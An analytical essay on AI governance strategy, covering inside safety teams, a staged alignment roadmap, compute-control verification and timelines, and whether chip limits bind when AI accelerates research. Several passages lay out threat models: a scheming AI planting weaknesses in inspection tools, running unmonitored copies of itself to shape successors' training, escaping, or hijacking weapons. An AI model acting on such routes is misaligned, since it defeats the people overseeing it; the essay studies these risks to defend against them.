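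Shah did not think this disagreement mattered much, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3 percent. His main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone's work harder. Even finding out what another team is doing, he said, means bothering busy people. He thought information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, and he would bet that more Anthropic and OpenAI employees would agree than disagree. He allowed that the ten might be able to review the company's internal use of AI after the fact, especially if they combined this with analysis the company wanted anyway. Someone else thought he was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose production systems are unusually complicated.

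Other commenters worried that the company might restrict information so tightly that a safety team couldn't see the risky work, or stop hiring people who cared about misalignment because they caused trouble. They also worried that it might use AI to run its most important project with a handful of trusted staff that included none of the ten.

How outsiders should help the ten depends on whether the irresponsible company is clearly ahead. If it is, *Ten people on the inside* suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on research the leader can adopt. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave research for general use to people elsewhere. In both cases, researchers need to prepare, in advance, techniques that take few resources to use.

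None of this limits how many chips the company has. Someone who expects this future would reasonably put very little effort into chip treaties, even if treaties would be the best remedy in a different future.

### A roadmap for a company that will spend its lead

A company in Plan C has more options because its leaders are willing to slow down. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2040*, wrote a draft alignment roadmap for such a company, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises. They assume that a responsible company is ahead and that a competitor will overtake it within one to twelve months if it stops. The roadmap has four phases:

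1. Preparation lasts until AI speeds up the labour of AI research and development about threefold. Until then, the systems are too weak to pose a major existential danger by themselves or to transform safety research.
2. Mitigation and elicitation begins when AI might plausibly scheme and could do serious harm. The company puts safeguards around its systems and gets as much good safety work out of them as it can.
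3. The pause begins when the company has an AI that is capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, though perhaps not yet trustworthy enough. The company stops increasing its general abilities and spends most of its lead making it trustworthy.
4. After the handover, AI systems manage the development of their successors and deal with competitors. The company should keep part of its lead for this phase, so that they don't have to rush.

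Clymer's arithmetic explains why Greenblatt and Larsen put the pause late. If AI made research ten times as fast, the two to nine months of Plan C would yield twenty months to seven and a half years of work. But the company first has to reach that level without losing control of its systems. The distillation's writer points out that the roadmap seems to assume, without stating it, that the risk before then is fairly low. Greenblatt and Larsen do accept some risk of losing control early in exchange for more time later.

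In the roadmap, compute controls are something for AI to build. During the middle phases, the company uses AI labour to gain time by making governments more willing to slow down and making a slowdown easier for them. AI systems could design monitoring features for chips and better ways to prove which calculations a data centre has run. They could search for secret projects. They could also inspect a rival's work and reveal only whether the rival complied. If this persuades governments to act, the world moves from Plan C to Plan B or A.

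The roadmap also includes research on weapons, such as missiles and drones that could attack data centres. Greenblatt and Larsen call this obviously dangerous and add that a misaligned AI might hijack the weapons.

Leaving verification to AI labour is a problem because the company doesn't yet trust the AI that will do the work. A scheming system could leave a weakness in an inspection method and exploit it later. According to the distillation, verification is among the kinds of work that need safeguards if AI does them, and people can check much of the result or have one team attack what another has built. These safeguards might satisfy the company, but they are much less likely to satisfy the Chinese government, which would be evaluating inspection software that an American company's AI had written within the past few months.

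A company may also have reason to slow down earlier if American developers can coordinate with each other, their security is poor, and Chinese developers advance mainly by using leaked American models and algorithms. Slowing down would then barely reduce the American lead, because the Chinese developers would slow down too. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that American companies might match the speed China could manage without the leaks. Export controls would make this strategy more valuable, because China would be slower on its own with fewer chips, which would let American companies slow down further.

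A company can also apply a compute control to itself. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that an AI will tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its aims. To do this, it might run unmonitored copies of itself on the company's chips. The damage these copies could do would depend on how much compute they had, what else they could access and how long they ran. Tracking every job on the company's own clusters guards against unmonitored copies, and is one of the few compute controls that ten worried employees might manage to introduce. In the roadmap, an escaped AI is a less direct danger, largely because it would have to find a great deal of compute elsewhere.

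Greenblatt and Larsen write that even for this careful company, misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably. They also discuss letting rivals overtake the company, which Clymer calls self-destruction. They doubt that chief executives would allow it but think people may later see it as obviously right.

### Raising political will or working without it

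Greenblatt's figures can be used to compare work that increases political will with work that reduces risk at a given level of political will. If campaigners shifted five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the total risk of takeover would fall by 0.05 × (45 − 7) = 1.9 percentage points under his original estimates.

Suppose instead that researchers cut the risk within Plan D by a tenth, from 45 percent to 40.5. The total risk then falls by 4.5 points multiplied by the probability of Plan D. *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, puts that probability between 25 and 50 percent, according to Hamamoto, so the reduction is between 1.1 and 2.3 points. These odds date from 2026 and apply to the revised Plan D, in which companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety.

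| Risk estimates | Gain from moving five points from D to A | Gain from cutting D's risk by a tenth | Probability of D at which the gains are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's original figures (A 7%, D 45%) | 1.9 points | 1.1 to 2.3 points | 42% |
| With his later figure for A (A 19%, D 45%) | 1.3 points | 1.1 to 2.3 points | 29% |
| Lifland's figures (A 28%, D 75%) | 2.4 points | 1.9 to 3.8 points | 31% |

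In every row, the break-even probability falls within the authors' range for Plan D, so the two achievements are worth about the same. The risk estimates therefore can't justify putting most effort into Plans C and D without a judgment about how hard each achievement is.

If Plan A starts with a 3 percent chance, adding five points means making it almost three times as likely, which could be a great deal to ask of campaigners. On the original figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A does as much good as cutting the risk within Plan D by about 1.7 to 3.4 percent. A small research group might well find a safeguard that would cut the risk that much if a company adopted it. Raising the chance of a treaty between the United States and China by a full point would be an extraordinary achievement for a small group of campaigners. This difference in what a small group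 can accomplish is probably the best argument for Greenblatt's conclusion.

The simple calculation understates both gains. A safeguard that ten people could implement in Plan D will usually work in the other plans too, where companies have more money and patience. Campaigners who fail to get a treaty may still lower the risk by getting something less. With Lifland's figures, moving five percentage points of probability from Plan D to C+ lowers the total risk by one percentage point, a little over two fifths of the reduction from moving them to Plan A. Verification research is useful in fewer cases than such a safeguard, but a government with only months to decide whether an agreement is workable would badly need it.

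### Whether political will is fixed

The head of CeSIA objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as given, when people can change it. The objection applies less to Plan E, where Greenblatt makes raising political will the main task, and the roadmap for Plan C also includes raising it. But his recommendation to focus on Plans C and D would change if campaigning turned out to be easier than he supposes.

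*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* offers some evidence that advocacy could increase political will. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, so the first few additional advocates may accomplish a lot. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AI as capable as people or the loss of control over it, a number that had doubled about every five and a half months. By the essay's count, though, only about three had introduced bills. The essay also cites a study in which ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps, the most effective method of persuasion known, changed attitudes by just 0.08 standard deviations. It treats this small effect as a reason to repeat the message through many independent voices, and discloses that its writer heads CeSIA, an organisation that does this kind of work. The effect could equally be a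 reason to expect slow progress, which is a serious problem if AI can automate research within three years.

Part of the case for campaigning comes from Shlegeris, whom the essay quotes as saying that there is now a list of about 40 measures, none of which seem very hard, that would probably remove much of the problem of misalignment. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to carry out. Adding to the list will achieve little at a company that ignores it. Political will therefore matters even to the technical work Greenblatt wants for Plan D, because a law could make companies adopt safeguards that ten employees could never impose.

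Some people would rather work on verification now than on persuading governments. They expect governments to become concerned late, perhaps after an accident, and then to need inspection methods immediately. The head of CeSIA replies that concern probably won't rise fast enough by itself, and that basic verification methods are already good enough to start with. That may well be true of declarations of chip purchases and visits to known data centres. But many of the more demanding methods that Baker and colleagues describe are still untested, and an agreement lasting ten years would eventually depend on them.

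## Whether compute controls can be built before the forecast dates

Even someone who agrees that inspection methods would help might object that there isn't time to build them. They might argue that powerful AI will arrive around 2027, before compute controls can be negotiated and built, so effort should go to measures that work sooner, such as monitoring and weight security. Hobbhahn similarly assumes that no major treaty will arrive in time.

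The argument depends on two claims, one about when AI will arrive and one about how long controls take to build. The claim about AI's arrival has now been tested for almost two years. The claim about controls does not distinguish measures that take months from those that take most of a decade.

### Hobbhahn's forecast after two years

Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* gives his median forecast year by year. He published it at the start of January 2025, so the entry for 2024 describes the recent past.

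| Year | What Hobbhahn expected AI to do | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Half-hour machine-learning engineering tasks fairly reliably, and two- to four-hour tasks when people work hard to get the best out of the system | Already past when he wrote |
| 2025 | Two- to four-hour engineering tasks reliably, and sometimes a paper good enough for a conference workshop | Engineering late: OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of this length in October 2026 |
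| 2026 | Eight-hour engineering tasks reliably, and sometimes research that a top conference would accept | Engineering late: 35 percent of four- to eight-hour research tasks |
| 2027 | Replace a top researcher at an AI company | Not yet due |
| 2028 | Work as 10,000 to a million automated researchers, and automate nearly any knowledge job | Not yet due |
| 2029 | Automate more than 95 percent of the economically valuable tasks of 2024, with much better robots | Not yet due |
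| 2030 | Run in billions of superhuman copies throughout society, including politics and the military | Not yet due |

The figures for October come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how much the company's own agents help its researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they are estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four- to eight-hour tasks. Success also depends heavily on the type of work, as agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

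A 46 percent rate is not reliable, so by this measure Hobbhahn's forecast for 2025 was at least ten months late by October 2026. Monitoring training runs comes closest to what he expected, and none of these figures is ahead of his schedule. They don't measure the quality of AI research, which was the other half of his forecast for both years.

The comparison is probably a little harsh on him. OpenAI's researchers give their agents real work, which is often messier than benchmark tasks, and they may give them harder work as the agents improve. That would hold the success rate down even if the agents got much better.

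Odds, the number of successes per failure, give a way to extend the trend. Over seven months, the odds grew by a factor of about 2.9 on two- to four-hour tasks, from 0.30 (23/77) to 0.85 (46/54), and by a factor of 3.6 on the longer tasks, from 0.15 to 0.54. If both rates continued, agents would succeed 80 percent of the time on both kinds of task in August or September 2027, and 90 percent of the time early in 2028. This is only a rough guide, because each trend rests on just two measurements. It would put the 2025 milestone about two years late but the 2026 milestone only about a year late, so missing the first date by two years doesn't mean that the automated researcher will also be two years late.

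An agent that can finish an eight-hour task is still far from replacing a top researcher, who also has to choose which tasks are worth doing. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents had worked for four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. People also set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. But agents had taken over enough routine troubleshooting that several teams stopped holding office hours for it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' agents were using up to $23,000 of computing a day, which suggests they were doing useful work.

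OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Hobbhahn's median forecast of 2027 now looks slightly early but still entirely possible. The faster scenario he mentioned, with an automated researcher by the end of 2025, did not happen. So the first half of the argument from calendar time still holds, with a delay of perhaps a year, and planners should still take the possibility of an automated researcher before 2030 very seriously.

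### Six layers of verification

How long compute controls take to build depends on what they have to do. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that a developer's chips did the work it declared, that this work complied with the rules, that known data centres ran no other large workloads, and that there are no hidden data centres. A developer that wants to cheat will do so wherever inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch a violation 90 percent of the time in three of the tasks and 20 percent of the time in the fourth, they would catch that developer about 20 percent of the time.

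Six kinds of method could each do all four jobs if fully developed. Baker and colleagues call them layers, because a government could stack several and rely on one if another failed.

| Layer | How it works | What existed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | The chip keeps signed records of what it has run | Early versions on chips already on sale, probably too weak to resist a state |
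| Network taps | Separate devices record a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Designs. Some versions could attach to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware beside them |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show roughly how much computing took place, and trusted machines re-run samples of the declared work | Designs, with several problems in the analysis still unsolved |
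| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Ready for use after a little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready for use after a little preparation |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other, as they already do | In use |

The last three layers need little new technology and depend on people disclosing what they know. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. A government that wanted to build such a model secretly would have to keep a lot of people quiet or find a much smaller team that could build it.

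Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people involved in developing a model, and so the number who might reveal a violation. This is a particular problem if timelines are short, because the verification layers that a government can set up quickly get weaker when automated researchers arrive, and the technical layers that would replace them take longest to build. People would still be involved in work such as building and maintaining data centres, but they know much less about what is being trained there.

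Very little money had gone into the technical layers by 2025. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which are secure processors that sit with an AI chip in a tamper-proof case and check or restrict what it does. That would buy about 137 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each. Funders had announced another $2 million to $10 million for this kind of hardware in 2025. Because the field has had so little funding, its progress so far is weak evidence that verification is inherently slow to develop.

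### Fast measures and slow ones

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, estimates how long each layer would take, which Baker and colleagues don't do. The estimates date from November 2024, shortly before Hobbhahn's forecast. They are rough guesses and assume that governments badly want the result.

The fastest measures are administrative. A government could require every owner of AI chips to register them and record each sale, and could send inspectors to known data centres to count them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each measure would take less than a year to set up. New chips are much easier to register than old ones, because they come from fewer than 20 factories, while millions of older chips are scattered around the world with no central record.

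Limits on the connections between chips would also take less than a year to put in place. Thousands of chips training a large model must constantly exchange updates to its weights, but a group of perhaps 128 chips can answer users' questions and send out only text. Inspectors could therefore restrict each group to a slow outside connection. At one megabyte a second, the connection could carry more than 100,000 words every second, but an uncompressed update to a model with a trillion weights (two terabytes, at two bytes per weight) would take about 23 days to send. The group could still serve customers but would be almost useless in a large training run.

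This needs special networking equipment, cameras and visits, but not new chips or access to the developer's code. It would hamper services that send images or video, and better methods of training across distant sites could defeat it.

Remote checks of a chip's location would take longer to develop. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years, mostly because of the security the checks need. Servers around the world send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the responding machine is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key. If somebody can extract the key, another machine can answer in the chip's place.

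A secure processor added to existing chips would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Designing equally strong protection into the AI chips themselves might take three to five years. After that, new chips take more than a year to make up most of the world's stock, unless governments force owners to replace the old ones sooner.

Inspectors can sometimes do without special chips, because if they are allowed to read the code on a machine, they can find out what it is running. Few governments would let a rival's inspectors do that, though. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that any state can use alone, such as satellites, from methods that work only if the other state lets inspectors in. A government with little time but strong political will therefore has options besides waiting for special chips, which are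 slow to develop.

### How long arms-control talks took

Engineers can start developing compute controls before governments reach an agreement, but inspectors can't enter another country's data centres without one. The history of nuclear arms control gives some idea of how long an agreement might take.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, between the United States and the Soviet Union, took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles took six years, from 1981 to 1987, including a break of more than a year. START I, which cut long-range weapons, took nine years to sign and another three to come into force. New START took only about one year, in 2009 and 2010, but its negotiators could reuse much of what both sides had learned about inspection from START I.

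The Partial Test Ban Treaty is at first sight the most encouraging case because negotiators concluded it in less than two weeks, but talks on a test ban had been going on since 1958. The final negotiations took place in Moscow in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, which made a quick treaty possible. The treaty banned only explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

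### A simple timetable

The table shows when each measure would be ready if work on all of them started in January 2025, when Hobbhahn published his forecast, or in December 2026. It uses Scher and Thiergart's estimates and assumes no other delays. For features built into new chips, it adds one year to the design time to allow the chips to spread.

| Measure | Time needed | Ready after a start in January 2025 | Ready after a start in December 2026 |
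|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, and inspectors who count chips | Under 1 year | By January 2026 | By December 2027 |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | By January 2026 | By December 2027 |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 2 to 3 years | January 2027 to January 2028 | December 2028 to December 2029 |
| Remote location checks | 2 to 4 years | January 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to December 2030 |
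| Re-running samples of declared work | 1 to 5 years | January 2026 to January 2030 | December 2027 to December 2031 |
| Strong security built into new AI chips | 4 to 6 years | January 2029 to January 2031 | December 2030 to December 2032 |

What this means for a planner depends on when AI arrives:

| Powerful AI arrives at the end of | Ready after a start in January 2025 | Ready after a start in December 2026 |
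|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Registry, inspections and connection limits. Perhaps added processors, location checks and re-running | Registry, inspections and connection limits, with no time to spare. Re-running only if it goes very well |
| 2030 | Everything, except perhaps security built into new chips | Registry, inspections, connection limits, added processors and location checks. Perhaps re-running, and built-in security only at the very fastest |
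| 2035 | Everything | Everything |

The argument that there is too little time to build compute controls is strong for new hardware if the forecast AI arrives in 2027 and work starts only now. It fails for registries and inspections, which a single government can impose at home, and the November 2026 rule on remote access shows how quickly a government can act. An arrival in 2030 would leave enough time for most of the controls on the list, and an arrival in 2035 would leave enough time for all the engineering.

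Diplomacy is slower. Talks that began in December 2026 and went as fast as New START would produce a signed treaty around the end of 2027. At the pace of the first strategic arms talks, the treaty would be signed in the middle of 2029. It would take until early 2033 at the pace of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and until early 2036 at the pace of START I, which is too late even for the last row of the table. The better version of the argument is therefore that governments won't agree in time, which is a claim about political will rather than engineering.

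Starting 23 months earlier makes no difference if AI arrives in 2035, because every measure would be ready by then from either starting date. It makes a large difference if AI arrives between about 2027 and 2032, because a measure might then be ready in time only with the earlier start. Most people with short or moderately short timelines expect AI in this period, which gives them a reason to start on the slower measures now, provided they think anyone will use them.

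### Preparing for a crisis

Akash wanted verification methods ready in case something suddenly alarmed governments. Baker and colleagues suggest that the trigger could be an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss, or an experiment that gives clear evidence of severe danger. They take the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks as signs that a threat of this size can lead rivals to cooperate fairly quickly.

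If a crisis comes in 2028 and engineers started work in 2026, governments might be able to choose from registries, connection limits and the first processors for existing chips. If engineers wait for the crisis, governments will have little beyond site visits, spying and a total shutdown. A shutdown would be easy to check, but it would also stop AI-assisted safety research, and it becomes more disruptive every year as hospitals, banks and others come to depend on AI.

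Besides FlexHEGs, Scher and Thiergart say work needs to start early on data centres that rival states both trust, a secure supply chain for chips, chips that can run models but are poor at training them, and protection of model weights. Nearly every technical planner already lists weight protection.

This case for early work weakens if the crisis never comes or comes too late to matter. A misaligned AI might give no warning that governments could recognise. Money spent on inspection equipment that nobody installs could have gone to AI control, which a company can use whether or not its government is alarmed. This objection is less serious at present because the sums are small, but it would apply to a programme costing billions.

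### What an unfinished system can do

Compute controls may also help before they are complete, which people who argue from calendar time tend to overlook. Scher and Thiergart say a complete system should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, but they add that weaker measures can still help, especially several at once.

If each of the three layers that depend on people had a 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, a violation would escape all three about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so together they would catch about 78 percent of violations. The 40 percent is only an illustration, and the chances wouldn't be fully independent, since a state that is good at silencing whistleblowers is probably also good at preparing staff for interviews. But a government considering whether to cheat would have to take such a risk of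 exposure seriously.

An unfinished system can also give governments time to build a better one. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might use simpler methods at first and replace insecure chips later. Hobbhahn's timeline puts a year between the first automated researcher and the rapid improvement that follows. If a registry, some inspections and intelligence gathering could extend that to three years, engineers would have time to fit secure processors to existing chips.

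That hope depends on both sides accepting weak checks at the most tense moment of the race. A government may prefer to keep racing if it thinks its rival has a 22 percent chance of cheating undetected and would win everything by doing so. Unfinished verification is most useful for agreements in which a little cheating does little harm, such as a shared limit well below the level either side considers decisive.

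### Planning for more than one arrival date

Hobbhahn's rule that a 10 percent chance is enough to call for a plan also applies to later dates. His median forecast implies about an even chance that the automated researcher arrives after 2027, and many people who share his worries would put the chance of an arrival after 2030 well above 10 percent. They need a plan for that case too, which could include security built into new chips.

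Governance researchers were already arguing about this soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some thought that people who expected AI before 2030 should work on company practices rather than count on national laws, because governments would pass only weak rules on a subject that attracted so much attention. Others pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which became law in 2024. There was also an objection to choosing a strategy for "your timeline" at all, because moving the median forecast by two years changes the probability that AI arrives by any given year by only a few percentage points and so should rarely overturn a plan. One reply was that large funders can hedge across many dates but an individual can't, and may do better by choosing one date and trying to finish something by then.

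*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares how much good extra effort would do in worlds where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought calls this leverage, and it leaves aside how likely each world is. For someone trying to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk that the effort achieves, multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover.

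The usual case for concentrating on 2027 is that takeover is more likely in that world and fewer people are working to prevent it. Forethought accepts both points but thinks the future would be worth 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 world, mainly because a slower transition makes it less likely that a few people seize extreme power. An effort aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce the risk of takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much to do equal good.

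The choice also depends on how likely each date is. If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, work that pays off only by 2035 is better if it cuts the risk in 2035 by more than about 67 to 77 percent of what the alternative would achieve in 2027. If 2027 is three times as likely, the later work has to cut the risk by at least 2 to 2.3 times as much as the alternative. The 30 to 50 percent figure is very speculative, and someone who rejects it can set it to zero and compare the options using only the probabilities and the reductions in risk.

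Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on shorter timelines, while funders have more leverage on longer ones because it takes time to spend large sums well. A registry or inspection scheme seems to suit the first group, since it mostly needs people who understand the subject and have contacts in government. Secure processors are a better fit for funders because they need money, hardware engineers and several years of work. Few of those engineers would otherwise be working on alignment.

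Waiting would also make compute controls harder to impose. Forethought expects that China may be making its own advanced chips by 2035, in which case the United States and its allies could no longer limit its compute by controlling a few suppliers. It also gives China about an even chance of leading in AI by 2045. The most secure chips might be ready in 2035, but installing them in Chinese data centres would require China's consent. In 2026, China still depends on foreign chips, which gives the United States and its allies some bargaining power.

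## Whether limits on chips still bind when progress comes from software

Controlling the chip supply gives a government less bargaining power if developers can make up for missing chips with better software. Hobbhahn and Clymer both think software may improve extremely fast once AI can do AI research. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn forecasts that algorithms will improve faster than exponentially in 2028, with no hard limit, though he allows that hardware would still restrict scaling somewhat. He also cites Tamay Besiroglu's argument that hardware limits might hold back self-improving AI systems. He thinks this is possible, but finds software-only improvement plausible enough to base his median forecast on it.

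Chip limits can still matter when software progress comes from automated researchers, because those researchers and the experiments that test their ideas run on chips. A company that loses half its chips keeps all its human researchers but loses half its automated ones. Better software could, however, let a developer with few chips reach any given capability by using them more efficiently. Chips therefore matter more to a developer that has to find its own software improvements than to one that can copy other people's.

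### How long a shortage of chips delays a follower

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a project has a fraction *s* of the leader's chips and never gets any more, while algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *g* every year. The project reaches the leader's present effective compute when *s* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = 1, which happens after *t* = log(1/*s*) / log *g* years. With 1 percent of the chips and efficiency that triples every year, this takes log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. Shulman made a similar calculation about defectors but assumed that their number of chips also grows, which shortens the time.

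| The follower's chips | Efficiency doubles yearly | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seventh of the leader's | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 10 months |
| One hundredth of the leader's | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 8 chips against 100,000 | 13.6 years | 8.6 years | 4.1 years |

The first row is roughly China's position. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The comparison is rough because no single project has all of a country's chips.

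The leader gets the same better algorithms during these years, so when the project with 1 percent of its chips reaches the leader's old level, the leader still has a hundred times as much effective compute. A chip limit can therefore preserve a relative advantage long after it has stopped keeping a particular capability from the follower. That advantage is useful if the leader can use its stronger AI to defend against the follower's, but much less useful if the old capability was already enough to kill millions of people.

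The table also assumes that the follower gets every improvement as soon as the leader has it, without doing its own research. Followers can get many improvements by reading published papers, hiring people who know the methods, stealing secrets or training their own models on the outputs of better ones (distillation). Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are also not far behind closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that on cybersecurity the best open-weight model matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. But if the leader keeps its methods secret, the follower has to do its own research, and the table's calculation no longer applies.

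### Whether research itself needs chips

An AI researcher has ideas, writes code to test them and runs the tests on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this from Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>.

In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Enough extra labour can therefore always make up for missing compute. Compute could also be a stricter limit than this. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa gave an example from programming. If half of a researcher's work isn't coding, and code can't replace it, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. If experiments limit research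 in the same way, a million automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Suppose the project with 1 percent of the leader's chips has as many human researchers as the leader but has to make every discovery itself. Its software then progresses at 0.01<sup>0.45</sup>, or about an eighth, of the leader's speed. If the leader's efficiency triples every year, the project needs 33 years to reach the leader's present level, instead of the 4.2 years it would need at the leader's speed. Even if the leader's efficiency grows tenfold a year, the project needs 16 years.

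If the project's researchers are AI systems, it will also have only a hundredth as many of them, and the formula gives more than 400 years. That number is not credible because the formula assumes that a hundred times the resources produce a hundred times the progress, but large organisations duplicate a lot of work, and a project that is behind has easier discoveries left to make. Still, a shortage of chips hinders finding improvements far more than copying them.

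The same formula helps explain what a software-only explosion would require. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and all the researchers are AI systems. If the software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many researchers can run, but the number of chips for experiments stays the same. Research then goes 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or 1.46, times as fast. If the next doubling of efficiency takes less than 1.46 times as much research as the last, it arrives sooner and progress accelerates; if it takes more, progress slows. If experiments needed no compute, the threshold would be 2. The need for chips therefore makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, especially since better algorithms may also reduce the compute that experiments need.

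By this reasoning, a fixed cap on chips would slow every step in software progress but wouldn't change whether each step takes less time than the last. The cap could delay an intelligence explosion, but it would have to tighten as software improves to prevent one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in the Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect very fast change even without such a feedback loop. They argue that once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, roughly a century of technological progress should happen in a decade, even if compute stops growing soon and algorithms improve more slowly than before. They expect limits on compute to stop the loop eventually. They also suggest that faster algorithmic progress now might make the explosion milder, because less room for improvement would remain when it began. A commenter called this suggestion reckless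 because nobody knows at what point AI systems will start to improve themselves.

The contrary view is that AI progress has come largely from companies buying more chips, so limits on chips restrict its main source. *METR Time Horizons* describes how this dependence on chips led some people at AI companies to expect AI that matches people either soon or much later. Buying at the present rate would cost trillions of dollars after 2030, so progress would slow if the spending hadn't produced such AI by then. By November 2026, there was evidence from inside a leading company about how much of its progress still depended on chips.

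### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

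They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The public evidence was mainly an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

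METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80 percent of it was due to AI. People were still in charge, because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

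Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which a planner would most need to judge compute controls.

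Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster software must improve to double the growth rate of effective compute, which comes from both software and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software's growth rate has to more than double. Let *a* be the former growth rate of software and *c* that of training compute, both on a logarithmic scale. The total has to rise from *a* + *c* to 2*a* + 2*c*, so software has to grow at 2*a* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times its old rate. If *c* is between half of *a* and equal to it, software has to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. This is close to the threefold speed-up at which Clymer would have his imaginary company change its priorities.

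Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed of software progress depends on the square root of each. She rounds the software speed-up to between two and three. Without extra compute for experiments, labour must be worth four to nine times as much as before. She thinks the present figure for labour may be about ten, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said their best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

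Tadepalli doubts that researchers had no extra compute for experiments, because a sensible company would give them more chips if AI let them test far more ideas. In Greenblatt's model, when labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the acceleration. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent to AI labour and 36 percent to the additional research compute. Under Cotra's assumptions, labour and research compute would then each have risen only two to three times above trend, instead of labour alone rising four to nine times.

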